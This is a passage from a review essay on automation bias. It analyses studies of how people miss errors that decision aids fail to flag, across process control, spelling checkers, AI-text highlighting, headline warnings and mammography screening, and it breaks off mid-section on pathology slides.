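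Clegg, Wickens and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, with 49 participants who used the same simulated plant as Manzey's group. When the aid was right, 89% of participants' repair orders were correct on average. This fell to 17% the first time the aid was wrong, and was 66% in a later block without advice. Everyone went through these conditions in the same sequence, so participants had seen the aid fail before it stopped giving advice. The study also had no unaided group to show how hard each fault was. Participants had only 30 to 40 minutes of training on the plant, which may help explain why so few overcame the wrong advice.

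Some of these participants did the plant task at five in the morning and others at five in the afternoon. The morning group made more checks the first time the aid was wrong, but its diagnoses were no more accurate. This fits the evidence that people can look at the right readings without taking them in, although participants with so little training may not have known what the readings meant.

Wickens and colleagues attributed the errors after wrong advice to automation bias and the slower responses after missing advice to complacency. But the same kind of failure can have different causes. Across the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of them had not checked everything, which looks like complacency, but the other 16 had checked everything and still followed it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record what operators check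 and ask what they noticed.

Missing advice may also do less harm than wrong advice because people can tell that it is missing, which has little to do with complacency. In the experiment by Clegg and colleagues, the master alarm came on even when the aid gave no diagnosis, so participants knew there was a fault they had to diagnose themselves. A wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. A spelling checker gives no warning when it misses a mistake, because it leaves the word unmarked, as it does correct words. The finding that missing advice does less harm therefore does not show that unflagged faults are harmless.

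A closer test would have the alarm miss a fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people who had experienced such misses made fewer omission errors afterwards, but no fewer commission errors. Watching for faults that an aid does not announce may be a separate habit from checking the diagnoses it gives.

### Managing faults by hand again

Return-to-manual performance is how well operators do when they go back to working without an aid. In the last block of the first experiment, students who had used the aid diagnosed faults faster than in the first block and about as accurately. Practice with the plant had evidently helped them even though the aid had been supplying the diagnoses.

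Between the first and last blocks, however, students whose aid had left the actions to them became considerably better at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak, and they found the difference by combining the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third. The difference is also closer to a missed improvement than to skill loss, since it comes mainly from the other students' improvement.

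Two likely reasons why people manage faults badly after using an aid are too little practice at controlling the plant and a poorer picture of its current state. Bainbridge distinguished the manual skills needed to stabilise a process from the cognitive skills needed to diagnose it. The results fit a lack of manual practice, because the students did badly only at the job that the aid had done for them. They also started the last block after a break and faced six new faults, so an outdated picture of the plant is unlikely to explain a difference across the whole block.

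An operator who has to take over in the middle of a fault without having followed the readings may know how to control the plant but not what it is doing now. Researchers could measure this by stopping the simulation when the aid fails, hiding the display and asking operators what the current readings are and how they are changing. They could then brief half of the operators fully before letting everyone continue. If the briefing removed the problem, the likely cause would be that operators didn't know the plant's current state. If briefed operators still struggled, and did so with later faults too, lack of practice would be more likely. Both causes may operate together, because a practised operator can probably work out the plant's state faster.

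An aid does not always make that picture worse. In another of Ung's experiments, 20 chemical engineering students answered questions about the simulated plant at three points during each fault, and they scored better overall with a diagnostic tool that worked properly. It is unclear whether the tool helped after the harder fault was repaired. Ung reports scores of 73% with the tool and 88% without it, but writes in the discussion that the tool improved them.

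### What people learn by controlling a system

*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) used a design that separates what people have learned from the information they get while in control. Eighteen people either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The cursor's response to steering changed from time to time, and participants had to report each change. Those steering detected changes faster and more accurately.

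People who steer can feel and test the change through the control stick, and they may also learn more about how the system normally behaves. To find out whether this learning mattered, the researchers had some participants switch roles. *The Internal Model*, an earlier report on this design by Kessel and Wickens, describes three days in one role followed by three in the other. People who had steered first were better at detecting changes when they later watched the autopilot than people who had started by watching. They no longer had a stick to feel, so the advantage probably came from what they had learned. Extra time with the equipment does not explain the advantage, because a group that watched on all six days did not improve in the second half.

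Learning from watching did not carry over to steering. People who had watched first did somewhat better on their first day of steering than people with no experience, but the difference was not statistically reliable and had disappeared by the second day.

This supports Bainbridge's worry about newcomers who have only supervised an automated plant. It does not show that experienced operators lose their skills, because participants switched to watching immediately after three days of steering. The task also required continuous steering, whereas operators of the simulated life-support plant make occasional adjustments and get little information through their hands.

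### From students to plant operators

Manzey's group studied engineering students over a few hours. Professionals may behave differently because they know their plant much better and must stay alert for months, long after any instructor's warning.

The dispute over professionals is mainly about the degree of automation. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload while it worked, but they were less aware of what was going on and performed worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Manzey's first experiment fits it only in part, since the most automated aid gave the largest benefits but did not lead more students to follow the wrong diagnosis.

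Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for this trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They found none in the operators' performance and concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant failed in the nuclear experiment, while the system that guided operators through their procedures kept working. An aid that works properly may well help people deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show much about what happens when the aid itself is wrong. They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that it tested whether operators knew which readings mattered,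 not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased.

The reply defends its authors' own model, but its point about the valve is strong. It also accepts that the 18 studies behind the model included few real operators in realistic settings. The nuclear experiment therefore leaves open how often professionals would follow a wrong diagnosis.

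The effect of longer exposure is also uncertain. Manzey and colleagues think their experiments may underestimate the problems of returning to manual work, which would normally develop over months or years. More experience could make operators either better or worse at catching wrong diagnoses. They might grow careless during a long run of correct ones, but they would also be more likely to see the aid fail, and a single failure made students check more carefully for the rest of a two-hour session.

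## Proofreading with a spelling and grammar checker

People in the gauge experiments had ten seconds to catch each fault while doing two other tasks. A proofreader often has only one task, and the text stays there until they finish. Dennis Galletta and his colleagues (2005) found that even then, people using a checker can miss more of the errors it doesn't flag than people working without one.

### One letter with three kinds of item

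Sixty-five students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five correct passages that it also flagged, and five errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

A false alarm can lead to more than one wrong change. Galletta and colleagues give the example of "Multiple regression was run", which refers to a statistical method. The checker suggested changing "regression" to "regressions". If the writer accepted, the checker then underlined "was" and suggested "were". "Multiple regressions were run" is grammatical but means something else.

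The researchers counted how many items of each kind every student left wrong. They also split the students at the median verbal score on university admission tests, into 33 high scorers and 32 low scorers.

| Kind of item | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it flagged | High scorers left far fewer than low scorers | Both groups left fewer, and they no longer differed |
| Correct text it flagged | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did much worse |
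| Errors it missed | High scorers left far fewer than low scorers | High scorers left about twice as many as with it off, and did no better than low scorers |

High scorers were as likely as low scorers to introduce errors into correct text, and they had the largest drop in performance on the errors that the checker missed. Galletta and colleagues had expected the checker to mislead mainly the low scorers.

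Separating the three kinds of item matters because a single total would have mixed the checker's benefits with its harms. The five errors the checker missed were the same for students with it on and students with it off, so the difficulty of those errors cannot explain the loss.

High scorers normally notice more errors, so they had more to lose from using the checker, and their larger loss does not prove that they trusted it more. A student who doesn't know the difference between "role" and "roll" will miss that error with or without the checker. Researchers have also found a larger loss among the most able readers of mammograms.

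High scorers also had less to gain, since they could already find most of the flagged errors themselves. Whether a checker helps a writer overall therefore depends on the writer's ability and on the errors in the text. The researchers chose to include equal numbers of flagged and missed errors in the letter. In another test, which Galletta and colleagues cite, Word flagged only six of 20 common grammar errors. It catches ordinary misspellings much more reliably, so it may help a poor typist even if it doesn't help someone who confuses similar words.

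### Limits of the experiment

Five missed errors in one letter are a small sample of the mistakes people make. Examples in CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, a report on an earlier sample of 33 undergraduates, include "rolls" for "roles", "fined" for "find" and "Web sight" for "Web site". These all sound right when read aloud. The effect might be larger or smaller for a missing word or a wrong date.

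CBS News also reports that, with the checker on, high scorers made an average of 16 errors and low scorers 17. The letter in the published experiment had only 15 items, so the two counts are evidently not comparable.

Splitting students at the median verbal score discards information. Undergraduates' scores ranged from 460 to 720, with a median of 570, so students with 560 and 580 fell into different groups. The split cannot show whether the loss grows steadily with ability. Galletta and colleagues also do not explain how they assigned students to work with or without the checker, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

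Galletta and colleagues suggest that the loss occurred because high scorers trusted the software too much or wanted to avoid effort, but this explanation is less certain than the loss itself. Half of the planted items that the checker flagged were correct text, and dealing with these false alarms may have distracted students from the rest of the letter. A third group using a checker without false alarms could have tested this. The researchers also didn't record how students read, so a student who left "role-out" uncorrected may have skipped the line or read it and accepted it.

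The program is also old. A checker built on a modern language model can use context to flag "role-out". This makes it more sensitive, but does not show how carefully people look for the remaining errors, which may include well-written sentences that are false.

### Highlighting doubtful passages in AI-written text

Language models produce fluent text that sometimes contains made-up claims, so researchers have built tools that highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. A reader who checks such a text is looking for factual errors as well as language errors. To repeat Galletta's test with these tools, researchers would need to include false statements that the tool doesn't highlight and have a second group read the same text without highlights.

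Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, came close to this with machine translation. They had 12 professional translators correct translations from English into Italian, and another 12 correct translations from English into Dutch. In each language, three translators saw no highlights. The other nine saw possible errors highlighted, each based on one of three sources: corrections that other translators had made earlier, the translation model's own uncertainty, or a program trained to detect errors. The published rates can be used to compare how much of the unhighlighted text these translators changed with how much of the same text the translators without highlights changed.

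| Source of highlights | Dutch: changed by translators without highlights | Dutch: changed by translators with highlights | Italian: changed by translators without highlights | Italian: changed by translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier corrections | 11% | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Model's uncertainty | 12% | 8% | 4% | 11% |
| Trained program | 12% | 7% | 4% | 14% |

The Dutch results resemble Galletta's, since translators with highlights changed much less of the unhighlighted text than translators without them did. In Italian, they changed more of it. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Translators with highlights changed fairly similar amounts of text overall in the two languages, 9–11% in Dutch and 12–16% in Italian. The large difference was between the translators without highlights, who changed 14% in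 Dutch and 5% in Italian, and there were only three of them in each language.

Translators change wording they merely dislike as well as correcting errors. To measure corrections, the researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights fixed 16–20% more of these. But the tool highlighted most of the planted errors, so this mainly measures the benefit of correct highlights. Some translators said that after noticing errors the tool had missed, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

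Most experiments with AI-written answers have not measured how well people find the errors a detector misses. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people quiz questions about fictional company documents. Participants read an AI-written answer, which could contain planted false or unsupported statements, and could open the documents to check it. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlights from a detector and 84.4–87.5% with them. The detector had highlighted every false or unsupported sentence, so this part of the experiment shows the effect of highlights only when the detector misses nothing.

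Kamei's group then reversed the labels on half of a new set of 20 answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right when the labels were reversed and 90.0% when they weren't. The first figure is close to the earlier score without highlights, which suggests that wrong labels removed the benefit of highlighting but didn't make people worse than they were without it. The evidence is weak either way, because the questions were different and everyone did this part last. It also doesn't separate the effect of missing highlights from that of misleading ones.

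In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a tool that picked out doubtful details in long AI-written answers and ranked them. Compared with a simpler display that rated every sentence, the tool saved time, and people used almost none of their limited checks on correct statements. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. The study did not measure whether participants missed more errors in the unmarked text, and it had no group working without marks.

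Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested 192 people on eight difficult medical questions. An AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. For some participants, red shading showed how uncertain the AI had been about each word. These people agreed with the AI on 73.0% of the questions, compared with 67.4% for people without shading. They agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, so their accuracy did not improve. Another display, which showed the uncertainty of each step in the AI's reasoning, led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. The study compared whole answers, so it does not show whether people overlooked mistakes in the unshaded words.

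One way to find doubtful statements is to have a model answer the same question several times and highlight whatever differs between the answers. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that a false claim the model repeats every time gets the lowest uncertainty score. The claim is therefore not highlighted, and readers may assume it has been checked.

But readers often miss confident errors even without highlights. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two cars using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. On a question that the AI tended to get wrong, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked about it again. If readers rarely question a plain AI answer, highlighting other parts of it cannot make them much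 worse at finding the error. As with Galletta's low scorers, a small drop in detection might only reflect how few errors they would have found without highlights.

One result suggests that the effect does not occur everywhere. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had people mark errors in translations after a program had marked likely ones. The time per error fell from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality, and the researchers found little automation bias. They had chosen a program designed to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raised more false alarms, which leaves fewer errors for people to find on their own.

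### Warnings on some news headlines

Proofreaders can miss an unflagged error because they search less or because they take the missing flag as a sign that the text is correct. Studies of news headlines help isolate the second cause, since a headline is short enough to read in full. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that putting warnings on some false headlines can make people more inclined to believe the false headlines without warnings.

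In their first study, 5,271 participants each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw labels on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines got an average accuracy rating of 0.220 from participants who saw no labels. Participants who saw labels gave the labelled false headlines an average of 0.187 and the unlabelled ones 0.229, a real but tiny increase. About a fifth of the participants who were asked said that headlines without a label had been checked and verified.

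The second study used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of them. Without any stamps, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped, people were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the four unstamped ones.

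It was reasonable for readers to find the unstamped headlines more credible. Of the 32 headlines, 16 were true and 16 were false. Once 12 of the false ones have a stamp, 16 of the remaining 20 are true, so the chance that an unstamped headline is true rises from 50% to 80%. Readers who rely on the missing stamp can still be wrong about the other four false headlines.

The warnings also did more good than harm, reducing the sharing of false headlines from 29.8% to about 21% overall. If both effects stayed the same size, fact-checkers would have to label about 32% of false headlines for the benefit to offset the harm. In practice, the harm should shrink as they label fewer headlines, because a missing warning is then weaker evidence that a headline is true.

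A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines. This left four true and four false headlines unstamped, so an unstamped headline was now as likely to be true as false. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

A missing label can also mislead people when the label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. An unlabelled photograph may be genuine even though the claim it illustrates is false.

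Marking what is correct would not solve the same problem for a spelling checker. Pennycook's unstamped headlines represented ones that nobody had checked or, in the group without "TRUE" stamps, ones that had passed a check. But Word had checked "role-out" and found nothing wrong, so it would have marked the error as correct. An explicit wrong verdict may mislead people more than no mark. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when an AI assistant showed fact-checkers its verdict and reasoning, they did worse on the cases it got wrong than people without help. Some other forms of help produced no sign of over-reliance.

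## Reading mammograms with computer prompts

In breast screening, a reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms, usually two views of each breast, and decides whom to recall for further tests. Computer programs can help by marking suspicious areas. Their makers wanted to stop readers from overlooking these areas, and left it to the reader to judge whether a marked area was dangerous. A reader may take an unmarked image to mean that the breast is healthy, but the programs do not label any breast as healthy.

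The R2 ImageChecker was an early program for prompting readers of mammograms. According to Povyakalo and colleagues, its US labelling stated that readers who used it as directed were no more likely to miss a lesion than in ordinary screening.

### The UK trial of the R2 ImageChecker

In one evaluation, the ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers, but in another it placed an average of two prompts on each woman's films. Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London ran a publicly funded trial to see whether the ImageChecker would help in the British screening programme, where two people commonly read each set of films. If prompts helped less qualified readers find more of the cancers, such a reader might replace the second radiologist.

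Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians read 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers. Screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. A panel reviewed the original films and judged that the screening readers had missed these 20. Everyone read every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. The instructions were to examine the films as usual before looking at the prompts, which were on a separate printout.

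The trial found no significant average effect on sensitivity or specificity. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) obtained the raw data and grouped the cases by what the program had done.

| Type of case | Wrong decisions without prompts | Wrong decisions with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the program marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
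| Cancer that the program missed | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| All cancers | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| Normal case without prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Normal case with false prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The only statistically significant change was that readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose films the program had not marked.

Readers' sensitivity rose by 0.5 percentage points with the prompts. It would have risen by 10.5 points if they had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise decided as before. When shown the prompts, they still failed to recall one in eight of the cancers the program had marked. Researchers who watched readers at work saw them dismiss many prompts as artefacts or harmless features and, judging by the trial data, some of those prompts were correct.

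The readers' changes of mind suggest that the prompts influenced them. In 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings, the same reader made different decisions about the same cancer with and without prompts. Among these 422 pairs, the reading with prompts was the correct one 57% of the time when the program had marked the cancer and 45% of the time when it had missed it. If the prompts had no influence, the two percentages should have been about equal, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

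### The areas that readers marked

A decision to recall a woman does not show what the reader saw, but the readers had also marked suspicious areas on a diagram for each case. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, entered these marks into a database. They analysed 45 cases, leaving out the cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. An expert radiologist had identified 82 cancerous features in these cases, and the program had correctly marked 48 of them.

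Readers marked the 48 features 1.6 percentage points more often with prompts than without, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. Both changes are statistically significant, though the average change over all 82 features is not. This is the trial's best evidence of the effect, because it compares the same people looking at the same features, and the order of the two readings was random.

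According to the formula for the net effect, the program needed to mark about 74% of these features for the gain to offset the loss, but it marked 59%. This doesn't show that the program is harmful in general, because the features all came from cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. The readers were also new to the program, and a single expert decided where the cancers were.

False prompts changed behaviour more than correct ones did. Readers marked harmless areas 12.3 points more often when the program had marked them, and rated them as suspicious 4.9 points more often. So the readers looked at the prompts but had trouble telling the useful ones from the rest.

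### A set of films with many misses

The program had missed only 15 of the trial's 60 cancers. To learn more about such cases, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. It had marked only the wrong areas on 11 of those 20 and nothing on the other nine.

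Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set with prompts. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% for readers with prompts in the trial. The program's misses might have misled the readers, or the films might have been harder. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers go through the same films without prompts.

| Program's output | Number of cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts |
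|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations were partly right. The films were hard to read, since even readers without prompts missed about a third of the cancers. But readers with prompts missed many more, especially when the program had marked nothing. The differences were statistically significant for both kinds of cancer that the program missed, but not for the cancers it marked.

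Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding these, readers recalled 61% of the cancers when they had computer prompts and 73% when they did not. For cancers on films where the computer placed no prompts, the figures were 33% and 54%. Readers still did worse with the computer's help, but only five cancers of this kind were left.

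Readers without prompts recalled some cancers that the experienced readers could not see. Six of the 19 readers without prompts recalled one of these cancers and four recalled another, while no reader with prompts recalled either. The readers without prompts may have recalled the right woman because of a harmless feature, as readers in the UK trial sometimes did. Part of the raw difference between the groups may therefore reflect a general readiness to recall women rather than better detection.

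The readers with prompts may have been more reluctant to recall anyone to begin with. This is hard to rule out because Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Readers with prompts also recalled slightly fewer healthy women (their specificity was 90%, against 86%) and fewer of the correctly marked cancers. Neither difference is significant, but both would be expected from a more reluctant group.

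By a rough calculation using the usual bell-curve model of such decisions, a general reluctance that lowered recall of the marked cancers from 90% to 81% would lower recall of the cancers without prompts from 46% to about 31%. The readers recalled 21%, so the missing prompts probably had an effect of their own, though perhaps less than half as large as the full drop from 46% to 21%. But working with the program might also have caused the reluctance, if readers who expected prompts demanded more evidence before recalling a woman without one.

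The program also missed an unusually high share of the cancers in this set, two-thirds compared with a quarter in the trial. All the readers with prompts remembered the program from the trial, and nobody had told them it would do worse. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an aid becomes much less sensitive without its users knowing, but not how many cancers readers would miss in everyday screening.

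### A search cut short, or false reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching films without prompts too soon, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and let the missing prompt reassure them. The program is meant to help readers find features, so using it to judge a feature they have already found goes beyond its purpose.

The researchers had more evidence for the second explanation. In the observations in the 2005 paper, readers described their thoughts aloud as they worked. One said that without the prompt she would probably have let a case go, but she would now recall it. Others cited a missing prompt as evidence against recall. Alberdi and colleagues considered a shortened search plausible but found no evidence of it in the trial or in the two follow-up groups. But they had not recorded where readers looked, so they had little chance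 of finding any.

With prompts, readers marked fewer of the cancerous features that the program had missed. They may have overlooked these features, or noticed them and decided they were harmless, so the marks on the diagrams don't settle the matter either.

Treating a missing prompt as evidence that a case is normal can be rational. In the UK trial, the cases without prompts in each set of 60 were one or two cancers and six to eleven normal cases. At most a quarter of the cases without prompts were cancers, and in some sets fewer than a tenth were. In the later set of films, nine of the 27 cases without prompts were cancers. Readers who relied on missing prompts as much as the trial had justified therefore relied on them too much in the later set.

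They also had little chance to notice the change, since nobody told them which cases were cancers. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the new set. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so giving some weight to the absence of a prompt also spares healthy women unnecessary tests, as the trial's figures for normal cases suggest. Alberdi and colleagues therefore doubted that readers could, or should, ignore the absence of a prompt. They suggested teaching readers a procedure for giving it roughly the right weight. In the 2008 paper, they called "complacency" an unfortunate term for a dependence on prompts that might be unavoidable when a task is demanding and most prompts are false.

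This defence is weakest for difficult cancers, which the program tended to miss. Readers were told to look at the films first, but that evidently did not stop them from using the prompts in this way. Software could enforce the order by hiding the prompts until the reader has recorded a first opinion.

### A larger loss among the best readers

Povyakalo and colleagues looked for groups of readers that the prompts had helped or harmed. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's discriminating ability without prompts as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the normal cases scores 0.6, and one who recalls women at random scores zero. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

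The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with prompts and one for readings without, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They estimated the impact of the prompts for each combination of reader ability and cancer difficulty by subtracting the chance without prompts from the chance with them. A plot of these estimates suggested dividing the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 50%.

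Prompts raised the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six most discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without prompts, those six had recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%. With prompts, the six recalled about 26% and lost their advantage, as did the students with high verbal scores when they used a spelling checker.

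This did not show in the average because the average covered 3,000 pairings of a reader with a cancer. The small gain applied to 1,980 pairings and raised overall sensitivity by about 1.1 percentage points, while the large loss applied to only 90 and lowered it by about 0.4. The other pairings made little difference, so the overall change was close to the half a percentage point that the trial measured. A screening centre with more highly skilled readers or more difficult cancers might have had a net loss.

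However, the loss for the six readers amounts to about 13 decisions, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing where the effects were. Groups chosen this way will differ partly by chance, and the usual confidence intervals do not account for this. Taylor's group had looked for a difference between able and less able readers in the same trial and found none.

The selection of readers could also have produced some of the loss. Readers who score highest on one occasion tend to score lower on the next, because some of them were lucky. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, since discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity in the readings without prompts, but the correlation was close to significant, so this is weak evidence. The choice of cancers should have had the opposite effect, because films that people found hardest the first time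 should seem a little easier the next.

The 2008 analysis partly avoided the problem by rating readers and features on both readings. It still found signs of harm among the most able 10–20% of readers, but it used data from the same trial. Confirming the result would require new readers and new films, with the groups defined in advance.

Even if the loss is real, it may not come only from cancers the program failed to mark, since it had marked some of the 15 harder ones. When Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for marked and unmarked cancers, neither result was statistically significant. The prompts may have been mainly a distraction for the best readers.

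### Wrong advice about a mammogram

Later experiments often tested a different kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category for each mammogram. BI-RADS is a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

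*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms with correct suggestions and 20% of those with wrong ones. The rates were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. The study became a common reference for automation bias in radiology, but it shows that people follow wrong advice, not that they overlook what an aid leaves unmarked. It also included no readings without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged alone.

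Experience also protected readers from false prompts in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers assessed brain scans. When AI falsely marked a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

These findings don't contradict the larger loss among the best mammogram readers in the UK trial, because an experienced reader can check a false mark but gets no prompt to check a cancer the computer missed.

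### Cancers that current AI misses

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2004 experiment. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial program from Lunit, which marks areas and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. An eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed, alongside 26 that it marked.

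On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This fall of 32 percentage points is larger than any in the 2004 experiment, although the program is far more modern and the same people read the films with and without it.

But everyone read without AI first, so other changes between the two rounds could have contributed to the drop. Practice should have made readers better, but they may also have become less willing to recall women. Their decisions on 14 normal cases that the AI had falsely marked suggest that they did. They recalled 79% of these without AI and 61% with it, even though a prompt should, if anything, make recall more likely. By the same rough bell-curve calculation as before, a general shift of that size would lower sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed from 71% to about 51%, leaving 12 points of the 32-point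 drop attributable to the missing prompts.

The low scores on some prompts complicate this estimate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal case on which the program scored three areas at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and two did so with it. Readers may have taken the low scores as advice that the areas were probably harmless. If so, the program caused the fall in recalls on these normal cases, rather than a general change in the readers.

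Taib and colleagues found that readers made 0.44 fixations (steady looks at one point) per second on the missed cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they interpreted this as reduced search effort. This supports the idea that readers cut their search short, which the 2004 experiment could not test. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers lost almost half their sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but taken the missing prompt as reassurance. To separate the two causes, researchers could count how often readers looked directly at a cancer but did not recall the patient for further tests.

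Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and the readers had little experience with AI. Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of prompts, because readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases without prompts and 34 seconds over those with four or more. Lowering a given program's threshold reduces missed cancers but also adds prompts, so meeting both aims requires a better program.

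Other evidence supports the direction of the result but is less informative about its size. *The message matters* summarises laboratory experiments in which people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers also seem to have become less willing to recall women. Hall (2025) reports that AI made no difference to sensitivity or specificity in the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. As in the UK trial, this overall result could combine gains on marked cancers with losses on unmarked ones.

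Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had AI or a radiologist read each case first and then showed the marks to a second radiologist. The second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from AI, but they were mainly correcting false alarms. Final sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 85.2% when AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had, although the researchers had set the AI to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI. They always saw the first reader's marks, so the study has no unaided baseline, and the AI missed too few cancers to show how well people find the ones it misses.

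### Carcinomas on biopsy slides

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists classified 115 slides of tissue from the larynx as normal, low-grade or high-grade precancerous change, or invasive carcinoma. Each pathologist read all the slides once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart, with the order of the two readings randomized. The AI proposed a diagnosis for every slide and displayed its confidence level.

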